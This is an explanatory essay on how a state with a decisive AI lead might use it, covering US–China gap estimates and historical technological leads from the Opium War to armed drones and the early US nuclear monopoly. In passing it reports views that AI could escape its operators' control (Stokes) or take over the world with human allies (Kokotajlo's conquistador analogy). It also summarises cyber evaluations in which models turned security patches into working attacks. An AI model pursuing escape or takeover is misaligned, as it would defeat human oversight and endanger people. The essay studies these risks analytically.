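# What a state with a decisive lead in AI would use it for: invasion, domestic control, cyber operations or economic pressure

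## What is a decisive AI lead, and what do people expect it to be used for?

A decisive lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is an advantage so large that the state holding it could impose its will on other states, including powerful ones. On published measures, no state has one today. Governments and researchers debate the possibility because AI systems are improving quickly, companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the strongest ones, and a system that can write software or plan research can also help break into networks, design weapons and search surveillance records. A state that got far enough ahead might invade others, tighten control over its own population, spy and sabotage through computer networks, or trade access to its technology for political concessions. These uses overlap, since a tool that breaks into a foreign ministry's network can also break into a dissident's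 phone.

Much of the debate is about AI systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them in nearly every domain. Researchers at RAND (2026), an American policy research organisation, think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier, but they stress how uncertain this estimate is.

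### What the terms mean

"Ahead in AI" is an imprecise phrase. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts. He objects that the discussion leaves out factories, energy, logistics and alliances. Most published comparisons measure only how well models score on tests. A country can lead on test scores and trail in robotics, electricity supply or the number of officers who know how to use the software.

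A company's lead in AI becomes a state's lead only if the government can obtain the company's systems and direct their use. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* compares roughly $3.3 billion of US government spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. Here, "the leader" means the state that is ahead, and "the rival" means the strongest state behind it.

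The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the strongest term in this literature, "decisive strategic advantage", for technological and other superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite that definition and explain why people expect AGI to provide such an advantage. On this view, AGI would automate most or all labour, large numbers of AGI systems working together would then speed up economic and technical progress, and a large enough economic and technical lead would become a military one. Each step can fail separately, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the steps would lead all the way to domination.

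A state with a decisive AI lead can use it to make threats, even if it never carries them out. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop a rival from doing something, such as attacking one of the leader's allies. Compellence is a threat meant to make a rival do something or give something up, such as shutting down a data centre.

Invasion means sending armed forces to take and hold another state's territory. Coercion without invasion leaves the target's government and borders in place and pressures it through threats, sabotage or withholding something it needs. Suppose the leading state wants to use a neighbour's port. It could land troops there, or it could switch off the neighbour's electricity until the government signs a lease. A state that could invade may well prefer coercion, so evidence that AI would make conquest possible is not enough to show that conquest would follow.

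### Three sizes of lead

The smallest lead is one of months. The rival will match the leader's systems within a year or so, and until then the leader can do some things earlier or better.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two much larger advantages. One is "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state project power widely and subdue adversaries without overcoming nuclear deterrence. Weapons that might provide it include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. A state with this advantage could overwhelm most countries, but a rival with nuclear weapons could still threaten it with ruin.

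A "strategic monopoly" would also remove the protection a rival gets from its nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine sensors that expose submarines at sea, AI that locates every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent is a separate technical dispute. If it could, the rival's fate would depend on what the leading state wanted, which is close to what Bostrom meant.

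A lead of months is measured in time, whereas the two larger sizes are defined by what a state can do to others. Working out what a lead of months would let a state do requires an assumption about how fast military technology improves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a very strong one in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, where he writes that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. On that assumption, a six-month lead would be worth more than five years of weapons development at the old pace. At the old pace itself, a six-month lead would hardly matter, since armed forces routinely operate equipment that is decades old. Much of the disagreement about whether a small lead matters is about how fast military progress would be.

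### How large the lead is now

Judging by released models, the United States leads China in AI by a few months, though estimates differ on how many. Several estimates compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models that companies keep on their own servers. Because the strongest open-weight models have lately been Chinese, this comparison is a usable but indirect measure of the gap between the two countries.

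Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found an average gap of 8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by 8 points but came out more than eight months apart, so a gap in points translates only roughly into a gap in time.

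The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a larger lag for China that spring. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered the most capable Chinese model at the time, and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, with the gap widening. The Decoder cautioned that the agency probably has a political agenda and noted that the gap had held fairly steady on an independent index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

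There are two careful estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, a 32-step chain that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI warned against drawing conclusions about anything other than cyber. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put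 the lag at 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the higher number does not by itself show that the gap grew over the summer.

Readings from autumn 2026 conflict more sharply. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. Bloomberg's analyst had put the gap at 15% earlier in the year. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one, and suggested that the lag could grow to nine months. The nine-month figure is a projection, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that somewhat lowered Chinese models' relative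 standing. Bloomberg's 3% is a difference in scores on one public test and cannot be read as a length of time.

Public tests may generally make the follower look closer to the leader than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, from the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests could exaggerate the gap, because people who run them often use outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can lower an open model's score.

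Rankings also shift quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Outsiders can compare only the models they can test, and a company or agency in either country may have a better one in private. But even doubling the middle estimates gives a lead of about a year, and nothing in these figures suggests subnuclear dominance.

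### What shortens a lead, and what could widen it

Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* lists ways a rival could easily catch up with the leader in AI: espionage, stolen or leaked model weights, clever training on older hardware, and distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation requires many conversations with the stronger model but no break-in. According to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used fraudulent accounts to do this on an "industrial scale". In September the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a similar charge against Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains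 their progress.

Openly published models spread capability without theft, and nobody can recall them afterwards. They can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but a state with weaker models can make up some of the difference by running them more times.

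A state shrinks its own lead in AI if it is slow to adopt the technology. If its armed forces need two years to buy, test and train with a new system, and its rival is six months behind, the rival will have had an equivalent for 18 months by the time the leader's units have theirs. The contest then depends on which state fields the system faster. *National Power After AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, predicts that states will adapt their institutions to AI in different ways and gain or lose relative power as a result. History gives little reason to assume that the state that invents a technology will adapt to it best. Researchers at RAND cite Britain in the second industrial era and the Soviet Union in the information age as states that failed to adapt, and they find such failures so common that they look like the default.

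Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival that fears the leader will gain a strategic monopoly to sabotage the leader's AI projects, by hacking or even by striking data centres, before the lead becomes permanent.

The main reason to think a lead might grow instead is that AI can do AI research. If better systems produce better systems faster, the first state to start this loop could pull away. Many writers call this an intelligence explosion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, models two competing economies to examine when this happens. It tracks the gap between them in the quality of their technology, how widely they deploy it and how much hardware they own. Better technology leads to wider deployment, which generates experience that improves the technology and income that pays for more hardware. Diffusion of technology to the follower narrows the gap.

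A one-variable simplification shows the logic. Let *g* be the gap, let feedback add *a·g* to it each year and let diffusion remove *d·g*. Then

*dg/dt = (a − d)·g*

and the gap grows if *a* exceeds *d* and shrinks if it does not. A net rate of 35% a year doubles the gap in about two years, and the same rate with a minus sign halves it. The size of the initial lead matters less than which side of the threshold the two economies are on.

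Sytsma ran simulations over thousands of combinations of assumptions, and the lead became permanent in some but not in others. An intelligence explosion was enough to make it permanent, but so was either reinvesting profits or learning from deployment in some cases. The follower's countermeasures worked much better early than late. The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly, that people can deploy it reliably and that nobody loses control of it, so the results show what could happen under conditions that favour the leader.

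Both countries already have some of this feedback. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their models speed up their own research. The difference would be in how strong the feedback is, and China's weak point is chips. Automated researchers run on chips, so a shortage limits how many a country can use. Tom's Hardware credits Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT with 2 petaflops (quadrillions of operations a second) at low precision, compared with 50 for Nvidia's Rubin.

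### From AGI to power

Jacob Stokes, a former White House and congressional adviser now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that a state that reached AGI first would not automatically become dominant. It would still have to convert the technology into wealth, power and influence, which requires AGI that can do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. Stokes thinks this conversion will sometimes prove unworkable.

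He proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China:

1. faster economic growth and higher output
2. a firmer hold over the information that people around the world receive
3. military capabilities that no state had before
4. misaligned AI, which acts on a large scale against the intentions of the people running it, or AI that escapes their control altogether
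5. knock-on effects in politics

The list covers losses as well as gains. A state that built AGI first and then lost control of it would be weaker as a result, and political upheaval at home could also weaken it. Only one of the five entries is military capability, which makes the list a useful corrective to writing that treats AGI as a weapon that will arrive on a known date.

Stokes's advice to Washington includes preparing to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, which implies that he thinks the US could catch up. He also doubts that Beijing is running a declared race for AGI, although interest there is growing. It may be hard to know who is ahead, and a state unsure of its lead has less reason to gamble on it. *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (Il Quotidiano del Sud, 2026) reports from his study that chips, data centres and skilled staff all have civilian uses, so they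 do not reveal a secret programme the way nuclear facilities can.

### What people expect the leader to do

**Military dominance.** Aschenbrenner expects superhuman hacking to cripple much of an adversary's forces, followed by drone swarms, robot armies and missile defences that upset deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Both claims are about what a leading state could do, and don't establish that it would choose conquest.

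**Seizure of power at home.** Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also warn that AI surveillance might support an unshakeable totalitarian regime. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz describing population control as China's whole purpose for AI. Others fear that a small group controlling the best systems could stage a coup, in a democracy or an autocracy.

**Gains mainly in cyber operations.** Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks's group both put hacking first in their lists of new weapons, and current evidence is strongest for hacking. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

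Researchers at OpenAI observed in February 2026 that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. *Tokenpolitik*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the AI contest as a competition to supply the world's data centres, power plants and models. A leading state's economy might outgrow others, or the state might make other countries dependent on what it sells.

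**Some expect a lead in AI to bring little usable advantage.** The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article from April 2026, argues that no single threshold in AI confers a decisive advantage and that the gains go to whichever country spreads the technology through its economy first. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had a strong motive to do so. This view fits the present lead of a few months well, but it is harder to defend for a strategic monopoly, which is by definition an advantage its holder can use.

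Some of these expectations conflict less than they appear to, because "mainly" can refer to the first use, the most frequent use or the use with the largest effect. An intelligence service could try a new model on a foreign network within days of getting it. The police might then use the same model to monitor millions of citizens every day, while its largest effect came through twenty years of faster economic growth. The first use of nuclear weapons also differed from their later use. The United States dropped two within a month of the first test, and governments have relied on them as a threat ever since. Someone who predicts "mainly cyber" because states will try it first and someone who predicts "mainly economic" because it will matter most by 2050 could both be right.

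## What did states do with earlier technological leads?

States have used earlier technological leads for most of the purposes that people now expect of AI. The table covers seven cases from the 1830s to this century. "Lead" here means the time before the target, or the leader's main rivals, had something comparable.

| Case | Technology and length of lead | Target | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
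| First Opium War, 1839–42 | Steam gunboats; about 25 years over China, none over France | Qing China | Coercion | Hong Kong, five open ports and an indemnity, but no occupation of China |
| Omdurman, 1898 | Maxim machine gun; about a decade over Sudan, none over European armies | Mahdist state in Sudan | Conquest | Anglo-Egyptian rule until 1956 |
| Cutting of German cables, 1914 | Submarine telegraph network; about 50 years | Germany | Blockade and interception | Britain read German messages, and the war went on for four years |
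| Air policing in Iraq, 1920s | Military aircraft; the rebels never had any | Rebellious tribes and Kurdish leaders | Holding territory already taken | Cheaper control, repeated revolts, formal independence in 1932 |
| Population registers, 1933–45 | Censuses, card files and punch cards; no lead over other states | Jews in Germany and the occupied Netherlands | Finding people to persecute | About three-quarters of Dutch Jews killed |
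| Radio in Germany, from 1933 | National broadcasting; no lead over other states | The German public | Propaganda | More Nazi support in most places, less in some |
| Armed drones, from 2001 | Remotely piloted aircraft with missiles; 10 to 15 years over most states | Mainly armed groups in weak states | Surveillance and killing | Many commanders dead, but the Taliban back in power in 2021 |

### Weaker states and armed groups

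In 1839 Chinese officials destroyed the opium stocks of British merchants, and Britain sent a fleet. An encyclopedia article, *The Steamboat*, says British planners knew they could not sustain a long land war in China and had learned from the American Revolution the danger of trying to occupy so large a country. Steam let them attack by river instead. Sailing warships struggled to go upriver against wind and current, but a shallow-draft iron steamer like the *Nemesis*, which reached China at the end of 1840, could tow them into position and attack forts from the side their guns did not cover.

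In July 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangzi, blocking the main route for grain to Beijing. The next month the Qing court signed a treaty in which it agreed to give up Hong Kong, open five ports to trade and pay 21 million silver dollars. Britain forced these concessions by seizing a chokepoint, a supply route that one side needs and the other can cut. It did not want to govern China and did not need to. Britain's lead lasted long enough for it to fight China again for further concessions between 1856 and 1860. A Chinese arsenal launched its first steamship only in 1868.

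Sudan is the one clear conquest in the table. On 2 September 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army of about 26,000 under Herbert Kitchener faced roughly 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state outside Omdurman. The Mahdists charged across open ground, and around 11,000 of them died, compared with 48 of Kitchener's men. Artillery and rifles did much of the killing, although the Maxim gun, which used its own recoil to reload, usually gets the credit. The army could not have brought these weapons to Omdurman without the railway that Kitchener's engineers had laid across the desert.

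Britain abandoned Sudan in 1885 and left the Mahdist state alone for eleven years, although it had Maxim guns for much of that period. It invaded in 1896, when Italy's defeat in Ethiopia and French ambitions on the upper Nile gave it a reason to. Within three weeks of Omdurman, Kitchener took gunboats upriver to Fashoda, where a French expedition of fewer than 200 men had raised its flag. He had the same guns as at Omdurman and could have destroyed the expedition within hours, but it had a great power behind it, so Britain bargained. Kitchener raised an Egyptian flag nearby and left the matter to London and Paris. The French government, which knew that the British navy was stronger than its own, ordered its men out in November.

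Britain's problem in Iraq was keeping territory it already occupied. A revolt in 1920 made the garrison ruinously expensive. In October 1922 the Royal Air Force took command and replaced much of the army with eight squadrons of aircraft, supported by armoured cars and local troops. When a village refused to pay taxes, aircraft could reach it within hours, drop a warning, and then bomb the houses and livestock. Spending fell steeply. But aircraft could not collect taxes or hold towns, so Britain still needed soldiers on the ground, and the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud rebelled repeatedly. Britain conceded formal independence in 1932 and kept its air bases.

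Armed drones gave the United States a similar ability to reach remote places cheaply. Predator drones first fired missiles in combat in Afghanistan in October 2001. A Predator could watch a house for most of a day and attack without risking a pilot. American drones later carried out strikes in Yemen, Somalia, Libya and Pakistan, including more than 400 in Pakistan. Drones killed many al-Qaeda and Taliban commanders, as well as many civilians, but they didn't determine who governed Afghanistan.

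Slow drones survive only where the other side lacks good air defences. Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019. American drone strikes mostly targeted armed groups. The main exception came in January 2020, when a strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Iran fired missiles at bases that housed American troops, and neither government escalated further. By then the United States had largely lost its lead. Iraq, Nigeria and Pakistan had flown armed drones by early 2016, China was selling them to buyers the United States had refused, and Islamic State was soon dropping grenades from hobby quadcopters over Mosul.

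### Britain's cables and a rival of equal rank

By 1914 British companies owned more than half of the world's submarine telegraph cables, and Britain could reach its main colonies over lines that touched only British territory. This advantage dated back to the 1860s and came from the size of British trade and from British firms' control of cable manufacturing and cable-laying ships.

Britain used its lead in undersea telegraph cables against Germany within hours of declaring war. On 5 August 1914 the cable ship *Alert* pulled up German cables in the English Channel and cut them. Germany then had to send its overseas messages by radio, which anyone could overhear, or over neutral countries' cables, some of which passed through Britain. In January 1917 British codebreakers intercepted a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the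 United States. Britain passed it to Washington, and its publication helped bring the Americans into the war that April.

German raiders also cut British cables, at Fanning Island in the Pacific in September 1914 and at the Cocos Islands in the Indian Ocean that November, but Britain had other routes and repaired the damage. Britain's half-century lead in a technology that governments and banks depended on gave it excellent intelligence and a tighter blockade, but Britain still fought four years of trench warfare. The cable network was harder to copy than a gunboat because a rival needed landing stations, repair ships and customers as well as cables.

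### Registers and radio at home

In the German and Dutch cases, the important advantage was how much more the state knew than the people it was looking for. Neither case involved a lead over other states, since many governments ran censuses and used punch-card machines, which the United States had introduced for its 1890 census.

IBM's German subsidiary, Dehomag, tabulated Prussia's 1933 census on punch cards, and the 1939 census asked Germans whether they had Jewish grandparents. In the Netherlands, the civil servant Jacob Lentz had built an unusually complete population register before the war, and he later designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. In January 1941 the German occupiers ordered Jews to register, and nearly all did. The occupiers deported about 107,000 of the country's roughly 140,000 Jews, and only about 5,000 returned. In France, which had no comparable record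 of religion, about a quarter of the Jewish population was killed.

The registers certainly helped, but this comparison can't show that they were decisive, because the Netherlands also had a harsher occupation government than France, a flat and crowded landscape with few places to hide, and no border with a neutral country. Historians disagree about how much the machines contributed, since clerks with ordinary card files could do most of the work. Dutch officials had built the register for ordinary administration under a democratic government, and an occupier could use it without adapting it.

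Radio allows a better test because reception varied from place to place. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas where people could pick up broadcasts with areas where they could not. People in richer or more urban districts bought more radios and also voted differently, so the study used predicted signal strength, which depends on the position and power of the transmitters and on the terrain between them and the listeners. A hill that blocks a signal is unlikely to affect votes in any other way.

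In Germany, radio helped whoever controlled it. While the Weimar government was broadcasting news in its own favour, the growth of Nazi support slowed in areas with radio access. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and his party took over the airwaves. By the election of 5 March, five weeks later, the effect had reversed. The Nazi vote rose from 33.1% in November 1932 to 43.9%, though radio accounts for only part of the increase, since the new government was also arresting and beating its opponents.

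Adena and colleagues found that under the dictatorship, radio helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Propaganda worked best where antisemitism had been strong for centuries, and it had the opposite effect where antisemitism had historically been weak. In this case, the best measured of the seven, radio strengthened views people already held much more reliably than it changed them.

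### Is there a pattern?

In these cases, how a state used its technological lead broadly depended on the size and strength of its opponent. The only new conquest was of a much weaker state, and Britain used air policing to hold down a country it had already occupied. China was technologically behind but too large to govern, so Britain took concessions. Germany was Britain's equal in 1914, and Britain used its lead for interception and blockade. At Fashoda, Britain used its strength to bargain. The United States also did not attack its main rival during its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949.

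The half of the pattern that concerns equals is weaker because it rests on very few cases, and the war of 1866 between Prussia and Austria does not fit it. Prussia went to war with a breech-loading rifle, the needle gun, which soldiers could reload lying down, while Austrian infantry stood up to load their muzzle-loaders. Prussia won in seven weeks and annexed Hanover and several other German states that had sided with Austria, although it took no land from Austria itself. Four years later France had a better rifle than Prussia and lost anyway, partly because Prussia had better artillery and mobilised faster. A lead over an equal can therefore encourage war, at least where the two sides already have a serious quarrel and neither expects to be destroyed.

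Leads over equals also tend to be short. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives several examples from the industrial era. France invented exploding shells for warships, but Britain adopted them faster and used them better. Other countries copied the German railway system after seeing its effect in the Franco-Prussian War. Britain built the first aircraft carrier but saw it as a way to spot targets for battleships, and the American and Japanese navies worked out that it was really a floating airfield.

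In CNAS's account, the American lead in stealth aircraft and precision weapons was unusually long, and others took decades to match it. Stealth has no civilian use, so no commercial market spread it. AI fits this pattern only partly, because its chips are scarce but finished models are much easier to copy.

### How far technology explains European conquest

Europe covers about 8% of the world's land, but between 1492 and 1914 Europeans conquered or colonised more than 80% of the world, according to Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*. If technology explains this, a large technological lead looks very dangerous for everyone without it. Two historians have studied at length whether it does, and they approach the question differently.

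Daniel Headrick's *Power over Peoples* covers Western weapons and ships from the Portuguese voyages of the 1430s to the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. His earlier book, *Tools of Empire*, explained how technology gave nineteenth-century imperialists their victories, while this one is largely about where it failed them. A review in the history journal Connections describes three advances that Headrick considers "necessary but not sufficient" for Western success. Steam power let Europeans reach places that winds and currents had closed to them. Medicine, above all quinine against malaria, kept them alive in the tropics. Weapons such as rifled guns and machine guns gave whoever had them at least a brief advantage.

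Headrick describes several cases where a technological lead did not bring victory. Portuguese sailing ships dominated the Indian Ocean for a century but could not beat Muslim galleys in the Red Sea. The methods that won Mexico and Peru for Spain did not work in Chile or in Africa. Connections reports that he finds a three-century stalemate in Asian waters. Firearms spread to the people Europeans wanted to conquer, and aggressors wasted their advantages through overconfidence, as Italy did in Ethiopia. He calls the belief that technology could bomb people into submission "a disastrous illusion", and thinks that the uncritical use of air power has often helped to lose wars.

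He argues that a technology gives power in a particular environment against a particular opponent, and that people tend to forget these limits after a few victories. The review faults him on details, including his account of the conquest of the Americas, but accepts his overall conclusions.

Philip Hoffman, an economic historian at Caltech, asks where Europe's lead came from, and why Europeans kept improving guns after others had slowed down. China invented gunpowder, and armies all over Eurasia used it with skill, so access to guns cannot explain the lead. H-France's review of his book notes that he dismisses both standard answers, disease and gunpowder, as insufficient. He still thinks guns mattered a great deal. Gunpowder "allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence", he told Caltech Magazine in *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016).

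His answer, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, is a model of war as a tournament. In its simplest form, two rulers fight over a prize worth *P*. Ruler *i* puts in resources *zᵢ*, each unit of which costs him *cᵢ* politically, and his chance of winning is his share of the total. He chooses *zᵢ* to maximise

*P·zᵢ/(z₁ + z₂) − cᵢ·zᵢ*

When both rulers do this, their total military spending comes to

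*z₁ + z₂ = P/(c₁ + c₂)*

In Hoffman's model, rulers spend most on war when the prize is large and both sides can raise taxes and troops easily. This spending leads to learning by doing, because the more rulers spend on a type of weapon, the more chances their gunsmiths and officers have to improve it. Setting up an army or a navy also has a fixed cost, which a ruler who is much less efficient than his opponent will not find worth paying. Sustained war, and therefore sustained improvement, requires opponents who are fairly evenly matched.

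Western European states fought rivals with guns and navies for centuries, but China mostly did not. A review of Hoffman's book *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* explains that Chinese taxes were low, that China's main enemies were nomads, and that defence against them left less money for navies. Chinese investment in guns rose and fell, and by the Opium Wars China's weapons were behind Britain's.

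The two accounts are largely compatible, since Hoffman explains why Europeans stayed ahead for so long and Headrick explains why their lead often failed to give them control. In Hoffman's model, intense competition between evenly matched states produces the military technology that third parties then suffer from, and the rivalry between European powers did most of its damage outside Europe. If the same holds for AI, states with no advanced AI industry might reasonably worry more about a close race between Washington and Beijing than about who wins it.

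Neither account does much to explain why rulers wanted empires. Historians of the late nineteenth century have pointed to naval strategy, pressure groups, raw materials and safe markets, and an abstract of Headrick's article *Imperialism and War Technology* notes that some denied that technology had made any difference. That seems too strong. A government might well accept 50 deaths to take a territory when it would not accept 10,000, so by making expeditions easier and safer, steamers and quinine allowed rulers to act on weak motives.

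### Mexico, Peru and the case for small forces

The conquests of Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean look like the best evidence that a modest technological lead can be enough for a takeover. Each man seized an enormous prize within a few years, with little support from home and a tiny share of the resources of the people he attacked. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, uses these cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) to argue that an AI system could take over the world without godlike technology. The argument also applies to a state that has such a system.

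Kokotajlo attributes the conquests only partly to technology. He suggests that if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests, while the people they met had never dealt with anything like them. Pizarro, for example, seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa much as Cortés had seized Moctezuma. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

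The most common objection is that disease helped the Spanish win. Smallpox reached Mexico during the conquest and killed a large share of the population, including much of the Aztec leadership. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the previous emperor, and the civil war over his succession had only just ended when Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 men. Kokotajlo replies in part that even if disease took away 90% of an empire's strength, a few hundred men would still have beaten a force hundreds of times their size. His critics do not accept that strength falls in proportion to population, because a state that loses nine people in ten may also lose its chain of command, its harvest and its ability to act at all. Kokotajlo also added a caveat that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading several histories of the period.

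He also replies that Albuquerque won without help from smallpox, against opponents who had guns of their own. But the Portuguese took ports and sea lanes, never an empire on the scale of the Aztec or Inca empires.

A more serious problem with the claim that a few hundred men conquered millions is that it leaves out their local allies. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous allies in the final assault on Tenochtitlan in 1521, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the attacking army. For the Tlaxcalans, the largest group of allies, this was a war against an old enemy, fought with Spanish help.

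In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter offered the Spanish conquests as an example of a decisive strategic advantage. Others answered that the Spaniards had relied on hostages and disease, and that rebels had joined them in large numbers, mistakenly believing they would benefit. Kokotajlo later replied that an AI system would have human allies too, and that its takeover might look from outside like a war between human factions.

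The most useful lesson from the Spanish conquest of Mexico is probably that a leading state does not have to supply the army if it can decide the outcome of someone else's war and control the settlement afterwards. Cortés's side broke its treaties with its allies once the Aztecs had fallen.

The cases are weaker as evidence about how often this works. Kokotajlo argues that he did not cherry-pick, because the conquistadors did not have many failures alongside their few successes, but Headrick's examples from Chile and Africa suggest there were many. The surprise was also hard to repeat. An Inca court in exile, which had learned something about its enemy, held out in the mountains until 1572. The Aztecs had no reports from earlier victims, whereas governments today can read about a rival's new model within hours and often rent access to it.

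### What seven cases cannot show

Four of these seven cases are British, and all seven are well known because something dramatic happened, so they are not a random sample. Historians write little about leads that a state held for twenty years and never used. Covert uses are also easy to miss, because a government that reads its rival's mail tries to keep it secret.

The cases suggest that when a technological lead ended in conquest, the victim was usually weak. But a small country worried about a future AI leader wants to know how likely a weak state is to be conquered. Weak states could be most of the victims and still be hardly more likely than equals to be conquered. Suppose there were 200 large leads over weak states, of which 10 ended in conquest, and 50 leads over equals, of which 2 did. Weak states would make up 83% of the victims, but the rate of conquest would be 5% for weak states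 and 4% for equals.

A proper dataset would have to start from leads, with a definition fixed before anyone looked at the outcomes, and include the ones that led to nothing. Its unit could be a pair of states in a given year, one ahead of the other in a named technology. For each pair it would need to record:

- how large the lead was and how long it lasted, counted from the date when the armed forces or police had the technology in use
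- the target's population, wealth, allies and internal divisions
- whether the two states already had a dispute, and over what
- every use of the lead, including threats, espionage and use against the leader's own population
- other causes that could explain the result, such as an epidemic or a civil war
- who controlled the territory or the policy in question one year, ten years and fifty years later

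The last entry would change whether several of the cases above count as successes. For example, a dataset that stopped after one year would count Afghanistan in 2002 as a success.

Even a good dataset would count some connected events as separate cases. Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow, and the Royal Air Force took methods from Iraq to other parts of the empire. The dataset would also include few cases of one great power having a very large lead over another, which is the situation the strongest claims about AI describe.

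## Why did the United States not use its nuclear monopoly for conquest?

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. For more than a decade after that, it had many times more nuclear weapons than the Soviets. It never attacked the Soviet Union, and its nuclear threats were mostly vague. This is the closest precedent for one great power having a very large technological lead over another, but it is a single case, and the lead was harder to use than the word "monopoly" suggests.

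### A small arsenal and few aircraft

The US government kept the size of its arsenal secret. Senator Brien McMahon complained in a 1949 speech that only a handful of people knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). The table gives the official figures, which the Department of Energy (1993) declassified, next to the higher US estimates and the Soviet estimates in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

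| Year | United States, official | United States, higher estimate | Soviet Union, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 640 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 1,005 | 50 |

The military stored these early bombs as separate parts, so the two American series may differ partly because people counted different things as weapons.

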